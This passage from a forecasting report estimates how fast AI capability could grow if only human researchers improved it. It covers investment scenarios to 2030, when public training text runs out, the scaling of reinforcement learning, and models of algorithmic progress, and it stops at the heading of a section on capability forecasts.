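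CSET misjudged how much companies would pay. A training run that looked too expensive for a research project became affordable once AI products had paying customers. Edelman and Ho could be wrong for the same reason, if revenue leads investors to take several steps at once.

But the size of the world economy leaves much less room for AI spending to grow than it did in 2022. When the largest AI projects cost millions of dollars, they could grow a thousandfold and still be a tiny part of the world economy. A thousandfold increase from today's $730 billion would be about six times everything the world produces in a year. Even so, forecasters can be wrong by several years about when spending growth will slow.

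### Three futures for investment

The table compares three spending paths to 2030. In the first, revenue keeps pace and spending grows by 40% a year. In the second, spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and stays there. In the third, it reaches $1 trillion, then halves in 2028 and does not recover by 2030. All three assume that the price of computing falls by 30% a year.

| Future | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output | Computing bought in 2030 (2026 = 1) |
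|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps pace | $2.8 trillion | 1.9% | 16 |
| Spending levels off | $1 trillion | 0.7% | 6 |
| Investment collapses | $0.5 trillion | 0.3% | 3 |

In the first future, buyers would spend about $8 trillion from 2026 to 2030. On the earlier assumptions about equipment life, wear alone would then cost about $1 trillion a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to cover all of that, their combined revenue would need to grow about 1.7-fold a year from its present $131 billion. Doubling the revenue target to pay for electricity, staff and profit would raise the required growth to about twofold a year. Both rates are below the 2.4-fold growth of autumn 2026, so this future is plausible, but revenue would have to grow at the required rate for four years from a much higher base.

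If spending levels off, buyers in 2030 would get about as much computing as they would have got in mid-2028 in the first future. The delay is only a year and a half, despite the large difference in spending, because cheaper computing makes up for much of the missing money. Growth in total installed computing would slow even more gradually. These results depend on how fast prices fall. If prices fell by only 20% a year, buyers would get a little over three times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026, instead of six times.

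The human-only path probably falls between these two futures. Revenue grew so fast in 2026 partly because models were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI doing some of the research. Slower improvement would give customers less reason to spend more each year. But many customers have barely begun to use existing models, so revenue could keep growing for several years even if new models arrived more slowly. A law restricting automated research might also frighten investors who had counted on faster progress, and they could cut spending before any customer did.

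A collapse would most hurt companies with fixed commitments. Anthropic would still owe money for computing it no longer had enough paying customers to use, and lenders who took back chips would have to sell them cheaply. But the chips would still work, and a developer with some cash could rent enough of them for a record training run, since the largest runs of 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing. The largest models might keep growing for a year or two after a crash. Computing would be scarcer in the early 2030s, when the old chips wore out and chipmakers lacked the factories they had cancelled during the slump.

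## Will training data run out?

Developers will probably use up the good public text on the web between 2028 and 2030, when pretraining runs reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. They would then continue pretraining, less efficiently, by repeating text, adding images and video, and having models write more text. RL instead needs tasks whose answers a computer can check. On the human-only path, people would have to build most of these tasks, at a cost of perhaps $50 billion a year by 2030.

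### Why bigger runs need more text

During pretraining, a model stores patterns from text in its parameters. A larger model trained on the same text soon has little left to learn, while a small model trained on far more text lacks the capacity to store its patterns. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in the same proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) still recommends it where fresh text is plentiful.

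Training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Under this rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. If all the compute went to pretraining, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. A run 100 times larger would need ten times as many of each, or about 410 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters.

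### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the supply of text from the size of Google's index. At about 250 billion pages, each with 7,000 bytes of plain text, or some 1,750 tokens, the index would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which uses a range for every input, gives 510 trillion, but the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

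Much of this text is not worth training on. The paper concludes from filtering experiments that developers can use 10 to 40% of it without much loss. That leaves around 100 trillion good tokens, but a developer can train on them several times, which the paper treats as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The adjusted stock is about 400 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the example run needs.

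Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest run to need the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date could now be a little later, because nobody has disclosed a run larger than Grok 4's. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year from that size, starting at the end of 2026, they will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2030. But many developers train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

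New human writing will not help much. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of web text to grow by 0 to 10% a year, while the text needed for a training run doubles each year if compute grows fourfold annually. The shortage may already have had some effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

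### Why sparse models need more

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that the limit is much closer for sparse models. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves compute. However, experiments from January 2025 found that sparse models need more text to make the best use of their compute. A model that uses 1 in 8 of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses 1 in 32 needs six times as many.

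Nesov multiplies 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta found for Llama 3, by six to get 240. This is 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, so a training run with the same compute needs about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as much text. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 would need 1,400 trillion. Colossus 2 could already do the smaller run in under 100 days.

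But these figures are for the most efficient use of compute. A developer with less text could train a larger or less sparse model on fewer tokens, giving up part of the compute saving from sparsity. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the advantage of sparse models well before it prevented developers from training better models.

### Repeating text

The usual guide to repetition is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that training on a dataset about four times is nearly as good as having four times as much text, and that further passes add less and less. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates that four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models, and those with more tokens per parameter, should repeat less. If frontier models could make only two useful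 passes, the 400 trillion tokens would shrink to 200 trillion, enough for a run of only 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Repeating training data too many times makes a model worse, because it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond a certain point, developers should spend additional compute on a larger model rather than on more repetition. It also found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, reduces the harm from repetition by about 70%.

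In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far compute can replace text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens but used as much compute as they liked. With standard settings, more passes over the text and larger models eventually made the results worse. Weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength fixed this. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised the figure to 5.17 times.

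A frontier developer would not have enough compute to copy this. The five models had 7 billion parameters in total, 700 times as many as the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, a single pass over 100 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, ten times the largest run a developer could probably power in 2030. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay achieved a factor of 2.09, so some of the gain requires less compute, but the experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens and their results may not hold at larger scales.

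The method looks more useful for specialised subjects, where text is scarcer and compute is relatively plentiful. Kim and colleagues gave eight copies of an existing model extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the eight copies scored slightly higher than one copy trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings.

### Video, private messages and paid writers

Estimates of how much data images and video would add depend mainly on how researchers convert them into tokens. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, which together would add about as much data as the adjusted stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 1,350 trillion tokens for video alone. In 2025, Epoch AI suggested that such data could expand the public stock tenfold or more.

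A tenfold increase in data would allow a training run 100 times larger, but only if models learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text, and nobody has shown at scale that they do. Epoch AI doubted in 2024 that images and video would improve reasoning much, and few researchers have studied how well learning carries over from one kind of data to another. Video could still be valuable for teaching models about the physical world, which text describes poorly.

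Private text is also plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that using both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on this text would be a grave breach of users' privacy, and much of it is low quality. Several companies own it, so no developer could easily combine it all.

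Paying people to write more text would cost too much. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, which is about a sixth as much text as the web already has. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to the industry's entire capital spending in 2026.

### Text written by models

Models can easily write enough training text. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is quality, because when researchers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the text those models write becomes more uniform and less realistic, a problem called model collapse.

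Mixing human text with model-written text helps. Kim and colleagues trained a model on human text combined with text written by an earlier model of the same size, and the new model did better than the earlier one. The human-only path allows this method as long as people design the procedure.

Generating good synthetic text also takes compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a model using ten times as much compute per answer, by working step by step, produces output about as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. A developer could use this output to train a successor with ten times the compute, but generating the text would take about as much compute as the training itself, roughly doubling the total compute for the run.

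Synthetic data has so far worked best where a computer can check the result. A developer can generate a thousand programs and keep only those that pass their tests. For an essay or a business plan, the developer has to rely on another model's ratings, and using more compute may stop helping once those ratings no longer distinguish good work from slightly better work.

### How far RL compute goes

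RL needs much less human material for each unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. But the problems have to be the right difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. As models improve, developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems.

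Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what RL compute buys, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute used and C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments B was about 2, so three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain and ten times achieves 99%. The best method in those experiments had a ceiling of 61% for a model with 8 billion parameters, however much compute was used.

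However, the ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Developers can therefore keep improving models with RL if they also make changes like these.

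In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He estimates from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Early increases added little to total training compute because RL began as a tiny share of it, but at fourfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take nearly seven years.

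Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data and that RL has probably become much more efficient since those models. It adds that RL lets models do some tasks they could not do with any amount of inference. Khatri and colleagues found that better methods gave large gains at the same compute, which supports the claim about efficiency. Ord's ratio is probably too pessimistic for today's methods, but he is right that the early increases in RL, which took little compute, cannot be repeated.

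### Does RL create new abilities?

If RL only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and a shortage of text matters more. Researchers can test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL. Nesov describes a 2025 paper in which the RL-trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. RL had made some solutions more reliable and others rarer.

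*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of RL depends on the task. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, models usually solved fewer mathematics problems after RL on mathematics than before it. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, RL raised the share that one model solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The paper also found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model.

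This does not prove the strategies were new, because a strategy the original model used once in 50 attempts would be missing from 16 samples about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. But in ProRL, a study cited by Khatri and colleagues, much longer training did seem to produce strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

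The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do a task that was practically impossible before. This may be one reason time horizons have grown so quickly.

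A more serious limit is that skills learned through RL often do not carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems. One model improved on many other kinds of task, while the other got worse at them. Developers may therefore need separate tasks for each kind of work they want a model to do.

### What it would cost people to build the tasks

AI companies already pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, told Transformer that building them depends heavily on human experts, who are in limited supply.

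On the human-only path, building a million tasks a year would cost roughly $3 billion and occupy about 10,000 people full time, if an expert costs $150 an hour and needs 20 hours to build and test each task with help from the AI tools of 2025. Anthropic alone spends more than three times that $3 billion on compute every quarter.

The cost rises if tasks have to get longer as models improve. At the baseline pace, time horizons grow eightfold a year. If the work of building a task grew as fast, a million tasks would cost $24 billion after one year and nearly $200 billion after two. But much of the material already exists. Forethought notes that developers can create a long task by asking a model to recreate complex software that people have already built. If the work per task only doubled each year, a million tasks would cost $48 billion in 2030. That is less than 2% of what the industry would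 spend on equipment that year if revenue kept pace.

At this rate, $48 billion would pay for 160,000 full-time experts, and recruiting that many would be harder than raising the money. Software and mathematics probably have enough experts to fill their share of the positions. In narrower fields, only a few hundred people may know enough to write good tasks, and they already have other jobs.

Some skills have no suitable training tasks, however much developers spend. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that models need practice to become good at most things, and that the necessary data often do not exist. For example, to train a model to run a company well for ten years, a developer would have to wait ten years to see whether an attempt had succeeded. The essay is about automated researchers, but the problem is at least as hard for human researchers. A method that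 learned from as few examples as people do would solve much of the problem, but without automated researchers, people would have to discover that method themselves.

### Data in the 2030s

Under the Chinchilla rule, a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run in 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the adjusted stock of public text. A 10^31 FLOP run in 2040 would need about 5,800 trillion, 14 times the stock. Sparse models would need several times more. Most pretraining data in the 2030s would therefore have to be video or model-written text.

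If synthetic text works as well as Epoch AI's estimate assumes, the main effect is a delay. Doubling the compute a run needs sets a developer back half a year while training compute grows fourfold a year, but about 1.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year, the middle case for chip output in the 2030s. If synthetic text works poorly outside mathematics and software, more pretraining compute would bring much smaller gains in other fields from about 2030, and progress there would depend on hand-built tasks and better algorithms.

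## How much can human researchers alone improve the algorithms?

Human researchers have recently been making AI training about 3 to 6 times more efficient each year. That pace depended on fast growth in the number of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. Both would probably grow more slowly on the human-only path. In a simple model of research, the yearly efficiency gain would be 2 to 3.5 times for the rest of this decade and 1.5 to 2 times by 2035.

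### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of three each year, or about 20,000 over nine years. The true figure could be lower, because developers with more compute may also have used better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could cut the total gain about tenfold. That would leave a gain of 2.3-fold a year.

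*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores instead of text prediction. It put 179 models on a single scale, an early version of ECI. According to Epoch AI, it then used training compute data to separate the frontier's gains from larger runs from those due to better software. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This rate is higher than the older estimate, probably in part because benchmarks capture gains from RL, which came too late for the older data and barely affects text prediction. The models date from before 18 November 2025, so people did almost all of the work behind the sixfold rate.

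The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later models catch up with an earlier frontier model. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and draws a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an unusually wide 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

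A commenter on the same LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objects that most of this result comes from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a developer uses five times as much compute as the best methods of the day require. If the best methods improve sixfold over the next year, an efficient developer can then match that model with a thirtieth of the compute. Better methods account for only a factor of six, and the remaining factor of five comes from the first developer's inefficiency.

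Followers can also train on answers from the model they are trying to match, which takes fewer resources than discovering how to build it. The leading developer has no better model to copy. Catch-up rates therefore help predict how fast a capability spreads, but the human-only path depends on the frontier rate of three to six times a year.

### Small training runs at Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes RL, and many of the models used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits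 many recent gains to algorithms but still calls compute an important foundation for research.

Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If a 2026 Claude model did better with less than a fifth of that, efficiency rose more than fivefold in about a year. This fits the sixfold estimate, although Grok 4 may have been inefficient too. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress comes from algorithms. Sixfold better algorithms combined with fourfold more training compute would make the share 56%, so a share of 60 to 80% would require faster algorithmic progress or slower growth in training compute.

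Using Kaplan's disclosure to forecast human research has two problems. First, "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and Nesov thinks in the same thread that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably did. Second, AI did part of the research in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why. Whatever the reason, AI was already helping when the loss began to fall faster, so the speedup is poor evidence of what people can do alone.

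Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of ECI. Researchers gained those ten points in the eight months between the first release in June 2024 and the last in February 2025, a rate of 15 points a year, almost entirely through changes after pretraining. Some of the gain probably came from using more compute for RL and longer answers, so 15 points a year is an upper estimate of what better methods achieved.

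### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Some methods help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is the main example. During training, it processes all the words in a passage at once, while the LSTM, which it replaced, processes them one at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute each improvement of the past decade saved. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions and recorded how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with other methods from the literature included, the total was less than 100-fold at small scale, far below the 20,000-fold gain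 in the historical estimate.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 suggests that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and the amount of training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the paper could reconstruct.

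Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and its benefit has grown as they have trained models with more compute. Suppose a method's advantage doubles whenever training compute grows tenfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows 1.5-fold a year without any new ideas. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage grows just 1.13-fold. Slower compute growth would then look like slower research progress as well.

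This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But other small-scale evidence also shows slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

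*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical LessWrong post from 2026, guesses at why nanochat, a program released seven years after GPT-2, can train a model to match it at a 600th of the original cost. It attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the hardware and 8 to better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year.

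These rates could be too low for frontier models, because researchers at the big companies were trying to improve large runs. Patel and Han argue that new model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures that appear only at scale. The rates could also be too high, because carefully filtered data helps a small model more than a large one, which has room to learn from mediocre text too.

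Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect is real but thinks it hardly matters for the way companies probably measure progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so it calculates a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, where they do as well as the old methods would with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because the company compares methods only a year apart, when compute has grown only threefold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across a decade.

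Davidson asks whether automated research could take off on a fixed stock of chips. For the human-only path, his correction mostly reclassifies gains from algorithmic progress to compute scaling. If a company updates its baseline each year, the growing advantage of old methods no longer counts as algorithmic progress, but it still makes each additional unit of compute more valuable. That benefit shrinks when compute growth slows. If sixfold progress needed the same proportional correction as Davidson's example, it would be about fourfold with training compute held constant.

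### A simple model of research

Slower compute growth also slows research, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on compute spending, so in that model a compute slowdown reduces the capability gains from both compute and better algorithms.

Economists usually model research as a balance of two forces. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes them: ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but society puts more resources into finding them. One way to write this is

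g = c × L^0.55 × K^0.45 / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, g is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers, K is R&D compute, and c is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli took the weights of 0.55 for people and 0.45 for compute from Greenblatt, and they are based on judgement rather than measurement.

Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold a year and R&D compute threefold, the top grows by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 3^0.45, or about 2.05. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the bottom grows by a factor of 6^β. Setting 6^β equal to 2.05 gives a β of about 0.4. With steady growth, efficiency's yearly growth factor is therefore the top's growth factor raised to the power of about 2.5 (1/β).

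Now suppose researchers grow 1.1-fold a year and R&D compute grows 1.3-fold, the low case for chip output in the 2030s. The top then grows 1.19-fold a year, and raising that to the power 2.5 gives about 1.5. Progress falls from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year even though the numbers of researchers and computers are still growing.

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column assumes that the past rate was threefold instead of sixfold. All figures are yearly multipliers.

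| Researchers | R&D compute | Algorithmic progress (past rate 6) | Algorithmic progress (past rate 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The second row uses the growth in chip output expected until 2030, and the third uses the middle case for the 2030s. The starting value of 3 for R&D compute lies between the 2.5-fold growth in world chip sales and the fourfold growth in OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025.

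The 1.5-fold yearly growth in the number of researchers is an assumption, and it affects the result moderately. If the number had doubled each year, more of the past progress would have come from hiring, and the bottom row would show 1.4-fold. If it had grown only 1.2-fold, the bottom row would show 1.7-fold. The weights barely matter in that row, because growth in people and growth in compute both fall to a little under a quarter of their old logarithmic rates. They would matter if only one slowed. If compute growth fell to 1.3-fold but the number of researchers kept growing 1.5-fold, progress would be 2.3-fold a year with these weights and 1.9-fold if compute had a weight of 0.7.

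The number of researchers can't keep growing 1.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a field with 5,000 researchers would have nearly 290,000 after ten years, compared with 13,000 if it grew 10% a year. Universities can train more people if salaries stay high, but that takes years, and many of the people best suited to the work may already be doing it.

Progress would also take time to settle at the rates in the table. If growth in both inputs fell overnight to the rates in the bottom row, efficiency would still improve 4.2-fold in the first year, 2.9-fold in the second and 1.9-fold in the fifth. Over ten years it would improve about 1,800-fold, compared with only 70-fold if progress dropped immediately to 1.5-fold a year. A forecast that leaves out the transition would therefore greatly understate progress by human researchers.

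But AI's help in 2026 has already used up some of the easier ideas. If that help put algorithms half a year ahead of where people alone would have taken them, people would start at about 3.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, which is also the second row's steady rate for the late 2020s. With the third row's growth rates after 2030, progress would slow to 2.0-fold a year by 2035 and 1.9-fold by 2040. For a past rate of threefold a year, the same calculation gives 2.1-fold until 2030 and about 1.5-fold from 2035. Scale-dependent methods could lower all of these figures somewhat, because training runs would also be growing more slowly.

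### Are people or computers scarcer?

In the formula, more computers can always make up for having fewer researchers. In practice, someone has to decide what to run, so at some point extra computers would help less.

Economists allow for this with a parameter, ρ. When ρ is 0, the inputs combine as in the formula above. When it is negative, a fixed amount of one input limits what can be achieved, however much of the other is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to study unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers. Research could go at most about 32 times faster if ρ is −0.2, and about 6 times faster if ρ is −0.4, a value estimated for workers and machines in US manufacturing. The paper gives the two inputs equal weight, so the same limits apply to unlimited computers with a fixed number of people.

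The human-only path would not get close to these ceilings for a long time. In the middle case, yearly chip output grows 58-fold over the 2030s. If a research staff of constant size got 58 times as much compute, its pace would rise 7.6-fold if ρ is 0, 5.1-fold if it is −0.2 and 3.6-fold if it is −0.4, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A shortage of people could therefore reduce the field's pace in 2040 by up to about half, but it would not stop progress.

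Forethought expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, because AI researchers have more ways to adapt than a factory does. They can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and extrapolate from the results. Forethought also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments near that size than they could ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence that researchers can manage with small experiments, though it is weaker evidence for methods that only work at scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that people took until 2022 to find the Chinchilla rule partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

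Talent may be scarcer than headcount or compute. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best researchers instead of its typical ones, and the median answer was sixfold. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, a company gains much more from hiring a few excellent researchers than from doubling its staff with average ones.

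Writing code faster also speeds up AI progress only modestly, partly because engineering is only some of the researchers' work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Keeping the coding tools of 2025 would therefore slow the human-only path somewhat, but good judgement about what to try would still be harder to supply than faster coding.

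### Limits on working in parallel

Trammell argues that adding researchers speeds up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first.

Some steps in AI research have to happen one after another. A training run has to finish one calculation before it starts the next, and a researcher often needs the result of one experiment to choose another. If a round of experiments takes a month, a team can do only twelve rounds a year, however many people it employs. Faster chips or better ways to learn from short runs would shorten each round. More staff would let the team test more ideas per round.

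Coordination is the other limit. Researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions should get the most computing power. They also need years of education before they can contribute, and some leave to found competing companies. Competitors keep their best methods secret, so several teams may spend months finding the same improvement.

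Trammell is mainly concerned with automated research, where the number of "researchers" could jump from thousands to millions. He thinks people have usually learned to divide up work quickly enough in the past, and that the number of researchers and their resources mattered more. This should stay true if only humans do the research, because a field growing by 10 or 30% a year has time to reorganise. He also says hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to find out when extra agents stop helping.

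Suppose that, because researchers duplicate some work, doubling both researchers and compute raises the pace of research only 1.4-fold instead of twofold. Past progress was still sixfold, so ideas must get harder to find more slowly than the first calculation assumed. The long-run rates in the table stay the same, but progress takes longer to fall to them. After ten years, efficiency in the bottom row's case would still be growing nearly 1.9-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold without the duplication.

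### Could one idea break the trend?

A few ideas were worth far more than the rest, which a smooth growth rate hides. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with a sevenfold gain, which is about 20% of nine years' improvement on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a much larger gain. Reasoning models are the most recent example, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that they appeared at about the time of the 2024 acceleration.

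The historical rates already include the effect of past breakthroughs. Adding a future breakthrough on top counts that effect twice, unless breakthroughs become more common or more valuable. If the transformer and reasoning models are the only two that count, one arrived about every six or seven years between 2012 and 2024. At that rate, the chance of none between 2027 and 2040 is about one in eight. This figure is rough because people decide afterwards which ideas were big enough to count.

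A breakthrough would matter more in a decade when algorithms otherwise improve slowly. A sevenfold efficiency gain equals 1.8 years of progress when efficiency improves threefold a year, but nearly five years when it improves 1.5-fold a year. Progress by human researchers alone in the 2030s would therefore be less predictable than the record suggests, with long stretches of modest improvement and occasional large jumps.

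The transformer and reasoning models also depended on compute. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and reasoning models needed a base model that could already solve some problems. People might have had similar ideas earlier and dropped them because the ideas did not work on the computers of the time. If so, some of the ideas that will matter in the 2030s may already be published, and slower compute growth would delay future breakthroughs as well.

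A method that needed much less compute and data would be the exception. The sceptical *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that, apart from the transformer and the correct way to scale it, researchers found less than a tenfold gain in core learning algorithms between 2018 and early 2026. But it also predicts that language models will eventually be replaced by a different kind of AI that doesn't get its abilities from training data and needs very little compute to train. Human brains show that learning from far less data is possible, but not how long people would need to work out the method. Past rates of progress within one kind of model do little to help predict that time.

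## How far would capability get by 2030, 2035 and 2040?

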